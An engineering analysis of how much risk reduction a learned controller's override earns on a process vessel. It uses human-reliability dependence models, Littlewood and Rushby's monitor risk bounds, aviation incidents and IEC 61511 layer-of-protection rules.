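Many risk studies still leave these errors out. In *Errors of Commission in HRA*, He, Andersson and colleagues (2018) surveyed nuclear plants and technical organisations around the world. Of the 17 that answered the question about errors made after an accident has begun, only four explicitly modelled those errors and their effects. Seven included them in their estimates of human error, but it was unclear whether they modelled the consequences. The other six left them out. Studies more often include human errors that start an accident.

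Like Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues, He and colleagues consider intended errors harder to recover from than slips such as turning the wrong switch, and they recommend that analysts concentrate on the intended errors.

#### Searching for harmful actions

So many wrong actions are possible that analysts need a way to narrow the search. The NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000) describes a method, ATHEANA, in which analysts look for error-forcing contexts, combinations of plant conditions and human factors that make a wrong action likely. The analyst starts with an accident scenario, identifies the systems it requires, and asks which actions could disable them.

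CESA, a method from Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute, works in the opposite direction. Its analysts list the actions that procedures require, pick out those that could disable important systems, search for scenarios in which each would be wrong, and then study and quantify those scenarios. This order would suit a learned controller with a short list of override commands. For example, the analyst would take the command "open the vent" and look for plant states that resemble overpressure but in which venting does harm.

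Reer, Dang and Hirschberg (2004), in *The CESA method and its application in a plant-specific pilot study*, tried the method on a Swiss nuclear plant, both to test the search and to estimate how much risk the errors add. Podofillini, Dang and colleagues (2013), in *A pilot study for errors of commission for a boiling water reactor*, later applied it to another reactor type. Reer (2008), in *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission*, lists four probabilities from the first study:

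| Inappropriate action | Situation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping safety injection | Loss of coolant | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Throttling or stopping feedwater and preventing a restart | Degraded cooling of plant components on the secondary side | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Shutting off cooling water to the reactor coolant pumps | Loss of AC power | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Starting a reactor coolant pump | Degraded cooling of plant components on the primary side | 1.2 × 10⁻² |

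The highest figure, nearly 200 times the lowest, is for a case in which the emergency procedure could mislead the operators, who also had a competing goal of preventing a steam bubble. The analysts took the figures from the THERP handbook and explicitly allowed for correction by other staff or after further readings. Reer warns that this approach tends to give low probabilities when conditions favour the operators, and that THERP's figures may not suit errors of decision at all.

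The ATHEANA examples in Reer's review give much higher probabilities for one of the same actions, stopping safety injection during a small loss of coolant. The probability is 0.01 if a pipe or vessel has ruptured and 0.1 if a safety valve has stuck open. The second is about 1,600 times the Swiss figure. The plants and methods differ, so the figures don't measure the same quantity, but part of the difference comes from context. The ATHEANA analysts treated a stuck safety valve as certain to mislead the crew, and they gave no credit for restoring injection in time to prevent the early loss of water.

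Other ATHEANA examples do credit recovery, and generously. In one, a failed gauge misleads the operators during emergency cooling, and they close a relief valve that needs to stay open. The analysts assign a probability of 0.088 to the gauge failure, 0.5 to the wrong action if the gauge has failed, and 0.1 to the crew's failure to correct it. The product is

0.088 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.4 × 10⁻³.

The 0.1 corresponds to the 0.8 that the vessel calculation uses for self-caused sequences. If the vessel's analyst used 0.1 instead, the controller would appear to correct 90% of its own errors.

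### What makes recovery credible

Credit for human recovery usually depends on new information, more time or a different person. A learned controller has only some of these, and often in a weaker form.

The controller constantly receives new readings, but they are useful only if they come from a source the original error did not affect. If the pressure gauge has drifted, another reading from it will not help, but a signal that the relief valve has lifted might, provided the controller has learned to respond to it. Rising pressure can make the problem more obvious, but it can also take the plant outside the conditions in the training data, where the controller may perform worse.

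More time gives people a chance to reconsider or to call for help. In the draft THERP handbook that the NRC published in 1980, Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence when two actions are close together in time or place. A controller can repeat its assessment many times a minute, but repetitions with the same inputs aren't separate chances to reconsider. The first error can also leave less time for recovery. The NRC's newer IDHEAS-ECA method accounts for this, and more generally for how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. For the vessel, the analyst would ask whether the gauge is still wrong, how fast the pressure is rising and how long remains before it reaches the limit.

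The controller has no separate person to correct its errors. Swain and Guttmann expect more dependence between people with similar training, status and responsibilities, and two copies of one model are more alike than any two operators. A separately trained model is a better check, though it may share training data and therefore blind spots. A human operator is better still if their alarm does not rely on the controller's own reading. Credit for the operator's response belongs under a separate heading in the event tree, because the override does not contribute to that response.

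Swain and Guttmann note that people who realise they have made a mistake may take extra care with the next task, which makes a second failure less likely. They leave this negative dependence out of their model because they consider it rare in nuclear plants. An AI controller could respond similarly only if it received information about the error and had been trained to act on it. Experiments are needed to establish whether models do correct themselves.

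### A range for the vessel

An analyst with no such measurements still has to put a number on the self-caused branch. THERP offers five levels of dependence, which Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reproduce from the final 1983 version, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. If p is the probability of failing the second task when it is independent of the first, the probability of failing it after a first failure is

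a + (1 − a) × p,

where a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The five levels are five values of a. For the vessel, p is 0.1, the override's failure probability on sequences that start elsewhere.

| Dependence | a | Formula | Override fails on self-caused sequences | Accidents a year | Reduction due to the override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | p | 0.10 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 times |
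| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.145 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 times |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.23 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 times |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.55 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 times |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 times |

All five rows include the 0.01 overpressures a year that other causes start and the override fails to stop, and the 0.01 a year that unneeded overrides cause. Only the self-caused branch differs between rows. Even with complete dependence, the override halves the accident frequency because it still stops most of the sequences that other causes start.

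The vessel's 0.8 corresponds to a degree of dependence of 0.78, which falls between high and complete dependence, where THERP has no level. Swain and Guttmann left this gap because an extra level would change the joint probability very little, and the change is indeed at most a factor of two. However, this may be the most important part of the scale for a controller checking its own work. The vessel's accident frequency rises by nearly half from high to complete dependence.

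The formulas also limit what a better override can achieve. Suppose engineers cut its failure probability on sequences that start elsewhere from 0.1 to 0.001. With high dependence, it would still fail on half of the self-caused sequences, and the accident frequency would fall by only about a quarter, from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. Even with low dependence, the failure probability on self-caused sequences would stay above 0.05. One of the ATHEANA examples uses 0.04 for failure to recover, which is below the THERP minimum for any level of dependence above zero.

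Applying the formula repeatedly to a controller that keeps rechecking the same situation can greatly understate the chance of continued failure. THERP makes each task depend only on the one immediately before it, so ten rechecks at high dependence would appear to reduce that chance to 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. If the misreading persists, all ten fail together, and the true figure could be close to 100%. Treating the whole series of rechecks as one attempt is safer.

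#### Using levels that were judged for people

These levels may not suit AI, because Swain and Guttmann chose them for people working in nuclear plants and nobody has calibrated them for AI. Their advice on selecting a level refers to things such as the distance between two switches or the similarity of two colleagues, and much of it has no clear equivalent in a learned controller.

The levels have little empirical support even for people. Yang and Park report that the levels had no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Swain and Guttmann described much of the draft as judgment, hoped others would verify it, and told analysts to use real data instead of the dependence model wherever such data existed.

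Yang and Park have begun to collect such data. They rearrange the formula so that the degree of dependence can be calculated from counts:

a = (m − w × p) / (w × (1 − p)),

where w is the number of trials in which the first task failed and m the number in which both failed. For the vessel over a century, the controller starts 5 sequences and the override misses 4, which gives (4 − 0.5) / (5 × 0.9) = 0.78 as before.

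They applied this to students raising a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. Across eight pairs of actions, the estimates ran from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of about 14%. In the two pairs that reached 100%, the actions matched on all six features the researchers recorded, including the type of task, the type of component and the area of the display. The theory of varying difficulty predicts this pattern, and a controller that reads the same inputs twice is an extreme case of it.

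The evidence is thin, however. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and of the two estimates of 100%, one is based on a single joint failure and the other on two. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, which pushes the estimates up when the first task has failed only a few times. The lowest estimate, 20%, comes from one joint failure among five failures of the first task. Yang and Park also assumed that p was 0.001 because they couldn't measure it free of dependence. They describe the analysis as preliminary.

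The lack of calibration matters less if the analyst uses the levels as a sensitivity range. They run from independence to certain failure, so the range covers every possible value unless the controller is better at stopping sequences it caused than sequences with other causes. For the vessel, the range is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year. If the plant's limit is 10⁻³, the vessel meets it at every level, and the analyst doesn't need to decide which level is right.

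If the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁴, whether the vessel meets it depends on the level of dependence chosen. The override must stop at least 40% of the sequences that the controller starts, and high dependence passes only narrowly. Swain and Guttmann advise taking the higher of two levels when in doubt, which here means complete dependence, so the vessel would not meet the limit. To justify a lower level, the plant would need to test the override on sequences that begin with the controller's own mistakes. Tests that begin with a failed pump or valve would not show how often the override stops those sequences, however many tests it passed.

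## When a barrier's own interventions cost more than they save

The vessel's override stops 0.10 overpressure sequences a year and causes 0.01, so the plant is better off with it. That could change if the override acted more often when it wasn't needed, or if the accidents it caused were worse than the ones it prevented. Littlewood and Rushby offer a way to weigh the two kinds of harm against each other.

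### A channel and its monitor

In their model, an operational channel performs all of the system's functions, such as moving fuel between an aircraft's tanks. A monitor raises an alarm when the channel violates a safety requirement. Other systems then ignore the channel's output, and something else has to take over its job.

A Type 1 failure is one of omission, in which the channel breaks a safety requirement and the monitor misses it. A Type 2 failure is one of commission, in which the monitor raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. Statisticians number the two the other way round, as does *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), where a type I error is a false alarm.

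Call the channel A and the monitor B. B is perfect with respect to omission if it would never miss a violation, however long it ran, and pB1 is the probability that it is not perfect in this sense. Over any short interval,

P(A fails and B misses it) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × pB1.

The first step holds because only an imperfect monitor can miss a failure. It is also pessimistic, because it assumes an imperfect monitor catches none. The second step multiplies two probabilities, which usually requires assuming that the events are independent. That is reasonable here because whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, and knowing it doesn't help predict whether A will fail in the next second. Dividing by the length of the interval gives a Type 1 failure rate of at most fA × pB1, where fA is the channel's failure rate.

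A perfect monitor never raises an unneeded alarm either. Let pB2 be the probability that B is imperfect in this second respect, and let fB2|np be the rate at which B raises unneeded alarms if it is not perfect (np) in this respect. The Type 2 failure rate is at most fB2|np × pB2.

Nobody knows these four values exactly, so an assessor substitutes estimates, which Littlewood and Rushby write with capital letters. They then add a term to each rate for equipment that the channel and the monitor share, and weight each rate by its cost:

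risk per unit time ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB2|np × PB2).

- c1 and c2 are the costs of a Type 1 and a Type 2 failure, each at its worst.
- FA is the estimated failure rate of the channel, leaving out the failures in M1.
- PB1 and PB2 are the estimated probabilities that the monitor is imperfect with respect to omission and to commission.
- FB2|np is the estimated rate of unneeded alarms if the monitor is imperfect with respect to commission.
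- M1 and M2 are the estimated rates of Type 1 and Type 2 failures that come from shared mechanisms, such as sensors.

Suppose engineers gave the vessel a simple separate monitor that read the same pressure gauge as the controller. If the gauge drifted low, the controller would overfeed the vessel and even a perfect monitor would fail to respond, which belongs in M1. If the gauge drifted high, the monitor might shut down a vessel that was operating normally, which belongs in M2.

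The shared terms can easily dominate. If a tenth of the controller's 0.05 errors a year came from the gauge, M1 would be 0.005 and FA 0.045. With a PB1 of 0.001, the Type 1 rate would be 0.005 + 0.045 × 0.001, or about 0.00505 a year. The gauge would account for 99% of that rate, so a second gauge would help far more than further proof that the monitor was correct.

Littlewood and Rushby consider a PB1 of 10⁻³ enough to reduce Type 1 risk substantially. For errors of commission, they want a PB2 of around 10⁻⁶, unless a false alarm does little harm or tests show that even an imperfect monitor would seldom raise one. The PB2 requirement is stricter because PB1 multiplies the failure rate of an already reliable channel, while no comparable factor reduces the rate of false alarms.

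This asymmetry matters for any barrier against rare events. In their version of the model for nuclear shutdown systems, the Type 1 term includes the rate of demands, but the Type 2 terms do not, since a barrier can misfire at any time. If better pumps and a better controller cut the vessel's sequences tenfold, from 0.15 a year to 0.015, the same override would stop only 0.01 sequences a year and would still cause 0.01, so it would no longer reduce the number of overpressures.

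A controller that checks the vessel ten times a second has about 315 million chances a year to intervene unnecessarily. Even keeping unneeded overrides to the vessel's rate of 0.5 a year would require fewer than two mistaken decisions per billion checks.

### Two aircraft

On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled after levelling off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida. It rolled steeply left and right and fell more than 3,000 feet, and one passenger was seriously hurt. During the upset, the captain's and first officer's main flight displays disappeared for two to three seconds, leaving the crew only the standby instruments. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

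The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains the loss. The computers that draw the displays checked for unreliable data by looking for readings that changed implausibly fast. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees a second, the computers reset and tested themselves. The stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the check removed accurate information just when the pilots needed it. The NTSB asked for a software change to prevent such resets during an upset. (Littlewood and Rushby describe a reset of an avionics bus, which carries data between aircraft systems, but their argument doesn't depend on which part reset.)

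The NTSB (1997) gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and then to use proper stall recovery techniques, so the monitor did not start the accident. The reset therefore belongs after the initiating event in an event tree, as an action that made recovery harder. It is unclear how much harder, since the crew did recover.

Littlewood and Rushby call the monitor's action inappropriate rather than incorrect, because the monitor did what its designers had specified. The designers wanted to detect faulty data but specified a check for implausible data. Implausible data are usually faulty, but in a stall accurate data can look implausible. Even a mathematical proof that the software met its specification would not have kept the displays on.

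In the other case, designers may have tried too hard to avoid a false alarm. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine over the Netherlands, and a second began to fail a few minutes later. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but it was in the wrong tanks. The crew opened the valves connecting the tanks, which saved the second engine, and landed at Amsterdam with three engines running.

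*Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*, from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), traces the trouble to two computers that managed the fuel. Automatic transfers between tanks stopped almost eight hours before the first engine lost power, most likely because the computer in charge could no longer send commands to the pumps and valves. The other computer did not take over, perhaps because an earlier fault had lowered its health rating. The computer in charge also sent the usual fuel warnings over separate data links, which the AAIB concluded had failed too. The AAIB could not establish the precise causes. Because one computer both ran the transfers and raised the warnings, the risk bound would count its loss under M1.

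A separate device also measured the fuel level and could trigger a warning when a tank ran low, but the aircraft's warning computers used its signal only if both fuel computers had failed. One was still partly working, so this condition blocked a true alarm. At a steady rate of fuel use, the backup signal would have given the crew more than 20 minutes' notice. Littlewood and Rushby suggest, as a plausible explanation only, that the designers added the condition to avoid false alarms, since a healthy fuel computer has more sensor data and can estimate the level better.

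False alarms had already made the warnings somewhat less effective. The AAIB found that crews of this aircraft type could expect a fuel computer fault message on about half of their flights, usually because the clocks of two processors had drifted apart. Pilots reset the computer and carried on, and many didn't record the fault. On this flight, one computer would not reset, and the crew were no more concerned than before about relying on the other.

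The trade-off was almost the reverse of the one on Flight 903. An unneeded low-fuel warning would have sent the pilots to a checklist, so suppressing it had little benefit. Airbus later wired the backup signal directly to the warning computers and changed their software so that either source could trigger the warning.

Littlewood and Rushby would also have monitored how the fuel was distributed rather than whether a tank was low. A low tank is a late sign of a transfer fault, and a check on distribution could have revealed it much sooner. By the AAIB's timeline, the first missed transfer occurred at 19:41, with more than five tonnes of fuel stuck in the centre tank. The tank feeding the first engine fell to the normal low-fuel threshold only at 02:58, half an hour before the engine ran down.

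How well a monitor works therefore depends on the property it checks, which is especially hard to assess for a learned override. An engineer can read the rule "more than 40 degrees a second" and ask whether a real manoeuvre could ever exceed that rate. A learned override responds to a property of its inputs that nobody wrote down, and that property may match real overpressure in some plant states but not in others.

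### Why a learned override cannot claim to be perfect

The idea of a possibly perfect channel came from Littlewood's work on the shutdown systems of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might reasonably have given it some chance of having no design faults.

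An assessor who claims a probability that the second channel is perfect does not have to estimate the covariance of the channels' difficulty functions. Perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so a hard demand that defeats the first channel does not make the second any less likely to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby give an example with a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the first channel, a 10⁻² chance that the second is imperfect, and 10⁻⁵ for faults common to both. The pair then fails on at most about 2 demands in 100,000.

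The evidence for perfection has to be strong. They have in mind a very simple program, an exact specification, and ideally a machine-checked proof that the program meets it. A single failure in final testing ends the claim, and the developers have to replace the channel. The vessel's override misses one in ten of the sequences that start elsewhere, so it is already known to be imperfect. Since it also makes unneeded overrides, PB1 and PB2 both equal 1, and the bound becomes

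risk per unit time ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA) + c2 × (M2 + FB2),

where FB2 is simply the override's rate of unneeded action. The first bracket is the failure rate of the controller with no monitor. The override gets no credit for what it stops and bears the full cost of its mistakes. This is still a valid upper limit, but it is of no use in deciding whether to fit an override that works nine times in ten.

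Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, point out that a perfect program and one that almost never fails both pass long runs of tests. Under their most cautious assumptions, even an infinite run of successes would not raise confidence that a program is perfect. They propose a weaker claim that might seem more achievable, "quasi-perfection", meaning a failure probability so low that the system is unlikely to fail in its lifetime. A reactor shutdown system that faces two demands a year for 50 years would need a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per demand to have a 99% chance of never failing.

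To support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, a learned override would have to handle about 30,000 test demands without a failure, drawn in the proportions that occur in real operation. Retraining would restart the count. A small network with one narrow task might manage this, but an override with a failure probability of 0.1 fails a thousand times too often.

What remains is to measure both kinds of failure and to enter the dependence explicitly. For the vessel, with the causes kept separate as before,

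risk per year = c1 × (E × qE + S × qS) + c2 × U × h.

E is the rate of sequences that start outside the controller, and S is the rate of sequences that the controller starts. The override misses a fraction qE of the first group and qS of the second. U is the rate of unneeded overrides, and h is the probability that one causes an overpressure. The dependence is in qS, which is 0.8, compared with 0.1 for qE. With both costs set to 1, the formula gives 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, as before.

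The analyst can leave out M1 and M2 only if the tests used the plant's own gauges and wiring. If the engineers tested the override on clean simulated readings, the measured rates omit sensor faults, so the analyst has to include both terms.

### The break-even rate

The override pays for itself as long as the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it causes:

(sequences stopped a year) × c1 > U × h × c2.

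The vessel's override stops 0.10 sequences a year, and each unneeded override has a 2% chance of causing an overpressure. If the accidents it prevents and causes are equally severe, the override does as much harm as it prevents at 5 unneeded overrides a year (5 × 0.02 = 0.10). The risk ratio, the accident probability with the barrier divided by the probability without it, is 1 at that rate and 0.4 at the vessel's actual rate of 0.5 unneeded overrides a year.

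An accident caused by an override often differs in severity from the one the override was meant to prevent. For example, an override that vents the vessel suddenly might cause a more or less severe overpressure than a slow overfill does.

| Severity of an overpressure the override causes, relative to one it prevents | Break-even rate of unneeded overrides |
|---|---|
| Half | 10 a year |
| Equal | 5 a year |
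| Twice | 2.5 a year |
| Ten times | 0.5 a year |

In the last row, the present override only just breaks even. An override can reach a factor of ten by disabling a later barrier. In the earlier example, where one in ten harmful overrides also disabled the relief valve, an overpressure caused by the override was 10.9 times as likely as any other to lead to an accident. A factor of 10.9 lowers the break-even rate to 0.46 a year.

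Dependence matters less here. If the override never stopped the controller's own sequences, it would still prevent 0.09 overpressures a year, and the break-even rate would fall from 5 to 4.5 a year. The chance of harm, h, matters far more. Raising it from 2% to 10% reduces the break-even rate to 1 a year. Littlewood and Rushby's worst-case costing is equivalent to setting h to 1, which would reduce the rate to 0.1 a year and rule out the present override.

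h is also the hardest figure to measure. Seven months without an unneeded override would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of unneeded overrides is below 5 a year. But if there are 0.5 unneeded overrides a year and one in fifty does harm, a harmful one would occur only once a century on average. Analysts therefore have to estimate h from simulation or from engineering analysis of what each override does to a healthy plant.

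Even harmless overrides cause losses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which tests a monitor for a car's vision system, treats unnecessary interventions as a loss of availability. The vessel's operator would lose production in the same way. It is better to record this loss separately from accidents, so that a reduction in lost production can't offset an increase in accidents.

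A monitor can detect trouble well and still fail the break-even test. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors for robots whose learned policies turn camera images and instructions into movements. The monitors passed in 61 of 75 verdicts based on detection and timing. However, none of the 15 combinations of monitor and test setting produced better outcomes through its interventions than never intervening, and only 5 produced better outcomes than random alarms at the same rate. A decoy monitor with an inverted signal also beat random alarms in all four settings.

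The alarms may have contained information despite the poor results. *RESCUE* found that a different intervention, triggered by the same alarm, could improve the outcome, though not always enough to make the monitor worth using. When nothing is wrong with the vessel, reducing the feed might do less harm than opening a vent. That would lower h without changing how well the controller recognises overpressure.

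### Moving the threshold

Engineers can also change how readily the override acts. Suppose it acts when its estimated probability of overpressure passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real sequences but also produces more unneeded overrides. The figures below are invented, except those for the present setting. Unresolved overpressures are those the override fails to prevent, and induced overpressures are those that happen only because it acted.

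| Setting | Missed, other causes | Missed, self-caused | Unneeded overrides a year | Unresolved a year | Induced a year | Total, equal severity | Total, induced ten times as severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very eager | 2% | 70% | 4 | 0.037 | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.837 |
| Eager | 5% | 75% | 1 | 0.043 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.243 |
| Present | 10% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| Reluctant | 30% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.002 | 0.077 | 0.095 |
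| No override | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

If induced overpressures are as severe as the sequences that start elsewhere, the present setting is the best of the five. If they are ten times as severe, the reluctant setting is best, even though it misses three times as many of those other sequences. If they are half as severe, the eager setting is slightly better than the present one.

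The analyst should use the break-even rate only to decide whether to have an override at all, and should judge each change of threshold by comparing the extra harm it prevents with the extra harm it causes. At equal severity, even the very eager setting is better than no override, but moving from the present setting to the eager one prevents only 0.0075 more overpressures a year and causes 0.01 more.

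Monitors of AI agents have the same trade-off. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm when a software agent keeps cycling through the same states. At a strict threshold, it raised no false alarms and caught 11.3% of failures. At a looser one, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The paper recommends the strict threshold for automatic interventions such as resetting the agent, and the looser one for alerting a person, who can easily dismiss a false alarm.

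Neither result carries over directly to a plant where failures are rare. The 86.4% figure depends on the share of test runs that failed. If failures were rarer, a larger share of the same monitor's alarms would be false. A finite set of runs without a false alarm also doesn't establish that the false-alarm rate is zero.

Some methods instead set a limit on false alarms in advance. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor for a learned certificate, a function meant to show that a system is avoiding unsafe states. As long as the certificate is valid, the chance of an alarm during an episode stays below a limit the engineer chooses. The limit does not cover how quickly the monitor detects a certificate that has stopped being valid, which the paper studies by experiment.

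An analyst still has to convert such a limit into a yearly rate. If the vessel ran 500 batches a year and each alarm triggered an override, a 1% limit per batch would allow up to 5 batches a year with an unneeded override. At equal severity, that would cancel the override's whole benefit.

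## What engineering rules and published risk models allow

Chemical plants and refineries have long had control systems that can both cause a hazard and protect against it, and the process industry has rules on how much risk reduction can be credited to them. The main ones are in IEC 61511, an international standard for safety instrumented systems, the equipment that brings a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. The standard distinguishes this equipment from the basic process control system, which keeps the plant running from minute to minute. According to *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004), the standard defines a basic process control system as one that responds to signals from the process, other equipment and operators, and performs no safety function with a rated integrity level. The vessel's learned controller fits this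 definition.

### How layer of protection analysis gives credit

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the method behind the Buncefield studies, is a reduced event tree that follows only the path on which every barrier fails. Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a set of training slides, describes the steps. The analyst picks a consequence, such as an explosion, and its highest tolerable frequency. The analyst then lists the initiating events, decides which barriers qualify against each one, and multiplies each event's frequency by the probabilities that its barriers fail. If the result is too high, the safety instrumented system has to reduce it to the tolerable level.

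Analysts usually take the failure probabilities from a list of round numbers:

| Barrier | Failure probability | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop | 0.1 | 10 |
| Operator response to an alarm | 0.1 | 10 |
| Spring-loaded relief valve in clean service | 0.01 | 100 |
| Safety instrumented function, level 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Safety instrumented function, level 2 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Safety instrumented function, level 3 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

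In the slides' example, a control loop on a distillation column malfunctions once in ten years and moves a valve towards its closed position, so pressure builds up. Only the relief valve gets credit, not the control system's interlock or the operator. The explosion frequency is therefore 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. The target is 10⁻⁵ a year, so the plant needs a safety instrumented function with a credit of 100.

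Deciding which barriers qualify takes most of the judgment, since the multiplication is easy. *LOPA in Action* (Bridges and Casarez, 2020) treats barriers as independent only if no single failure can disable two of them and the initiating event can't disable any. A barrier includes everything it needs to work, down to the small pipes that carry pressure to a gauge. A barrier therefore gets no credit if it needs power and a power cut starts the sequence, or if it relies on the same operator whose error starts the sequence.

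One of their worksheets applies the test to a group of storage spheres. The initiating event is an operator's failure to switch away from a sphere that is running low, with a frequency of 0.01 a year. The ordinary level reading and its alarm get no credit, with the comment "not IPL; part of the cause", where IPL means independent protection layer. A second alarm with separate level transmitters might qualify because it gives more than 60 minutes to change tanks, but Bridges and Casarez's rule would require someone other than the operator who forgot to switch to respond to it.

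The vessel's controller is in that operator's position when its own misreading has caused the overpressure, so the override gets no credit there.

LOPA also has room for unneeded overrides. Another of the worksheets begins with a safety function that stops the feed pumps because two level readings are falsely low, which happens 0.1 times a year. Hot liquid at 1,200 psi can then flow backwards from a reactor and rupture the feed drum. The control system gets no credit because its automatic response, opening a return line, is in the wrong direction. Operators get none because the drum could rupture within seconds. A function that closes a valve on low flow fails once in ten demands, and a pair of relief valves fails once in a thousand, so the drum ruptures

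0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ times a year.

The safety function's false trip has its own row and barriers. The vessel calculation treats unneeded overrides the same way. An analyst can easily forget to add such a row. Foord and colleagues observe that IEC 61511 implies that a safety system can only make a hazard less frequent. They seem to object that this ignores severity, but it also leaves out the hazards that a safety system creates.

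### Clauses 9.3.2 to 9.3.5

Clause 9.3 in the first part of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard is titled "Requirements on the basic process control system as a protection layer", and four of its sub-clauses are relevant here.

| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| 9.3.2 | A plant can claim a risk reduction of at most 10 for a protection layer in the control system. A note adds that the control system may also be the source of the demand. |
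| 9.3.3 | To claim more than 10, the plant has to design and manage the control system to IEC 61511. |
| 9.3.4 | If the control system doesn't conform to IEC 61511, the plant can claim at most one such layer in a sequence that the control system starts, and at most two in any other sequence. |
| 9.3.5 | Each of these layers must be separate from the initiating source, and from any other such layer, to the extent that the claimed risk reduction still holds. |

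Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a longtime contributor to the standard's committees, explains these clauses with the example of a fired heater. Liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox, and if the flow stops, a tube can overheat and burst. The control system's flow loop can fail and cut off the liquid, but the same system also sounds the alarm for a hot tube and turns the burner down to a minimum flame when the flow is low.

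Clause 9.3.4 allows only two of the three in one scenario. If a pump with its own manual switch fails, the plant can claim both the alarm and the minimum flame, for a combined credit of 100. If the flow loop fails, the plant can claim only one of them. Marszal adds that the minimum flame probably wouldn't qualify anyway, because it uses the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

He defends the limit of two with fault tree analysis. If two barriers share nothing except the control system's central processor, they can still achieve a combined credit of 100, but a third barrier can't raise it to 1,000. Some invented numbers show why. Let each barrier fail once in ten demands and the processor once in a thousand. Two barriers then fail together with probability

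0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1² = 0.011,

which is a credit of 91, close to the 100 that the plant would claim. Three barriers fail together with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1³ = 0.002, which is a credit of only 500.

A backup processor doesn't remove the problem. According to a note to clause 9.3.5, a hot backup controller, which stands ready to take over, isn't independent of the primary one because the two share components and are subject to the same undetected failures. Marszal points out that the backup takes over only if the system detects a fault in the primary.

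#### Stricter and looser conventions

Practice varies on whether one control system can count as both a cause and a barrier in the same scenario. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) is stricter: the table of barriers in its LOPA book allows credit for a control system only if it isn't associated with the initiating event. If the initiating event is a failed flow loop on the heater, this would rule out credit for the minimum flame and arguably the alarm.

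Bridges and Casarez also describe a looser convention, "approach B", which lets a control system count up to twice in a scenario if the two functions share only a motherboard. Petro Solutions' *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs*, a consultancy's blog post, also allows somewhat less independence if analysis and documentation support it. Clause 9.3.4 is closer to these looser approaches.

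These sources agree on the main points, but they are less independent than they look. For example, the Purdue slides carry Kenexis's name, and Bridges and Casarez take approach B from the same tradition of LOPA textbooks. The sources support the limits with engineering judgment and fault tree calculations, not accident statistics.

### The vessel under these rules

The table compares several ways of treating the vessel's override. The middle columns show how many overpressures reach the relief valve each year. The valve fails once in a hundred demands.

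| Treatment of the override | Other causes | Controller's own errors | Unneeded overrides | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit of 10 on every demand | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| No credit on self-caused sequences | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| No credit on any sequence | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
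| The vessel without an override | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |

A hasty reading of the standard leads to the first row. Clause 9.3.4 allows one protection layer even when the control system starts the sequence, and clause 9.3.2 allows it a credit of 10. But clause 9.3.5 also applies, and an override that fails on 80% of the controller's own errors reduces their frequency by a factor of only 1.25. The claim of 10 doesn't hold, so the analyst should remove the credit from that row:

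(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.01) × 0.01 = 7 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

This is the figure that complete dependence gave earlier.

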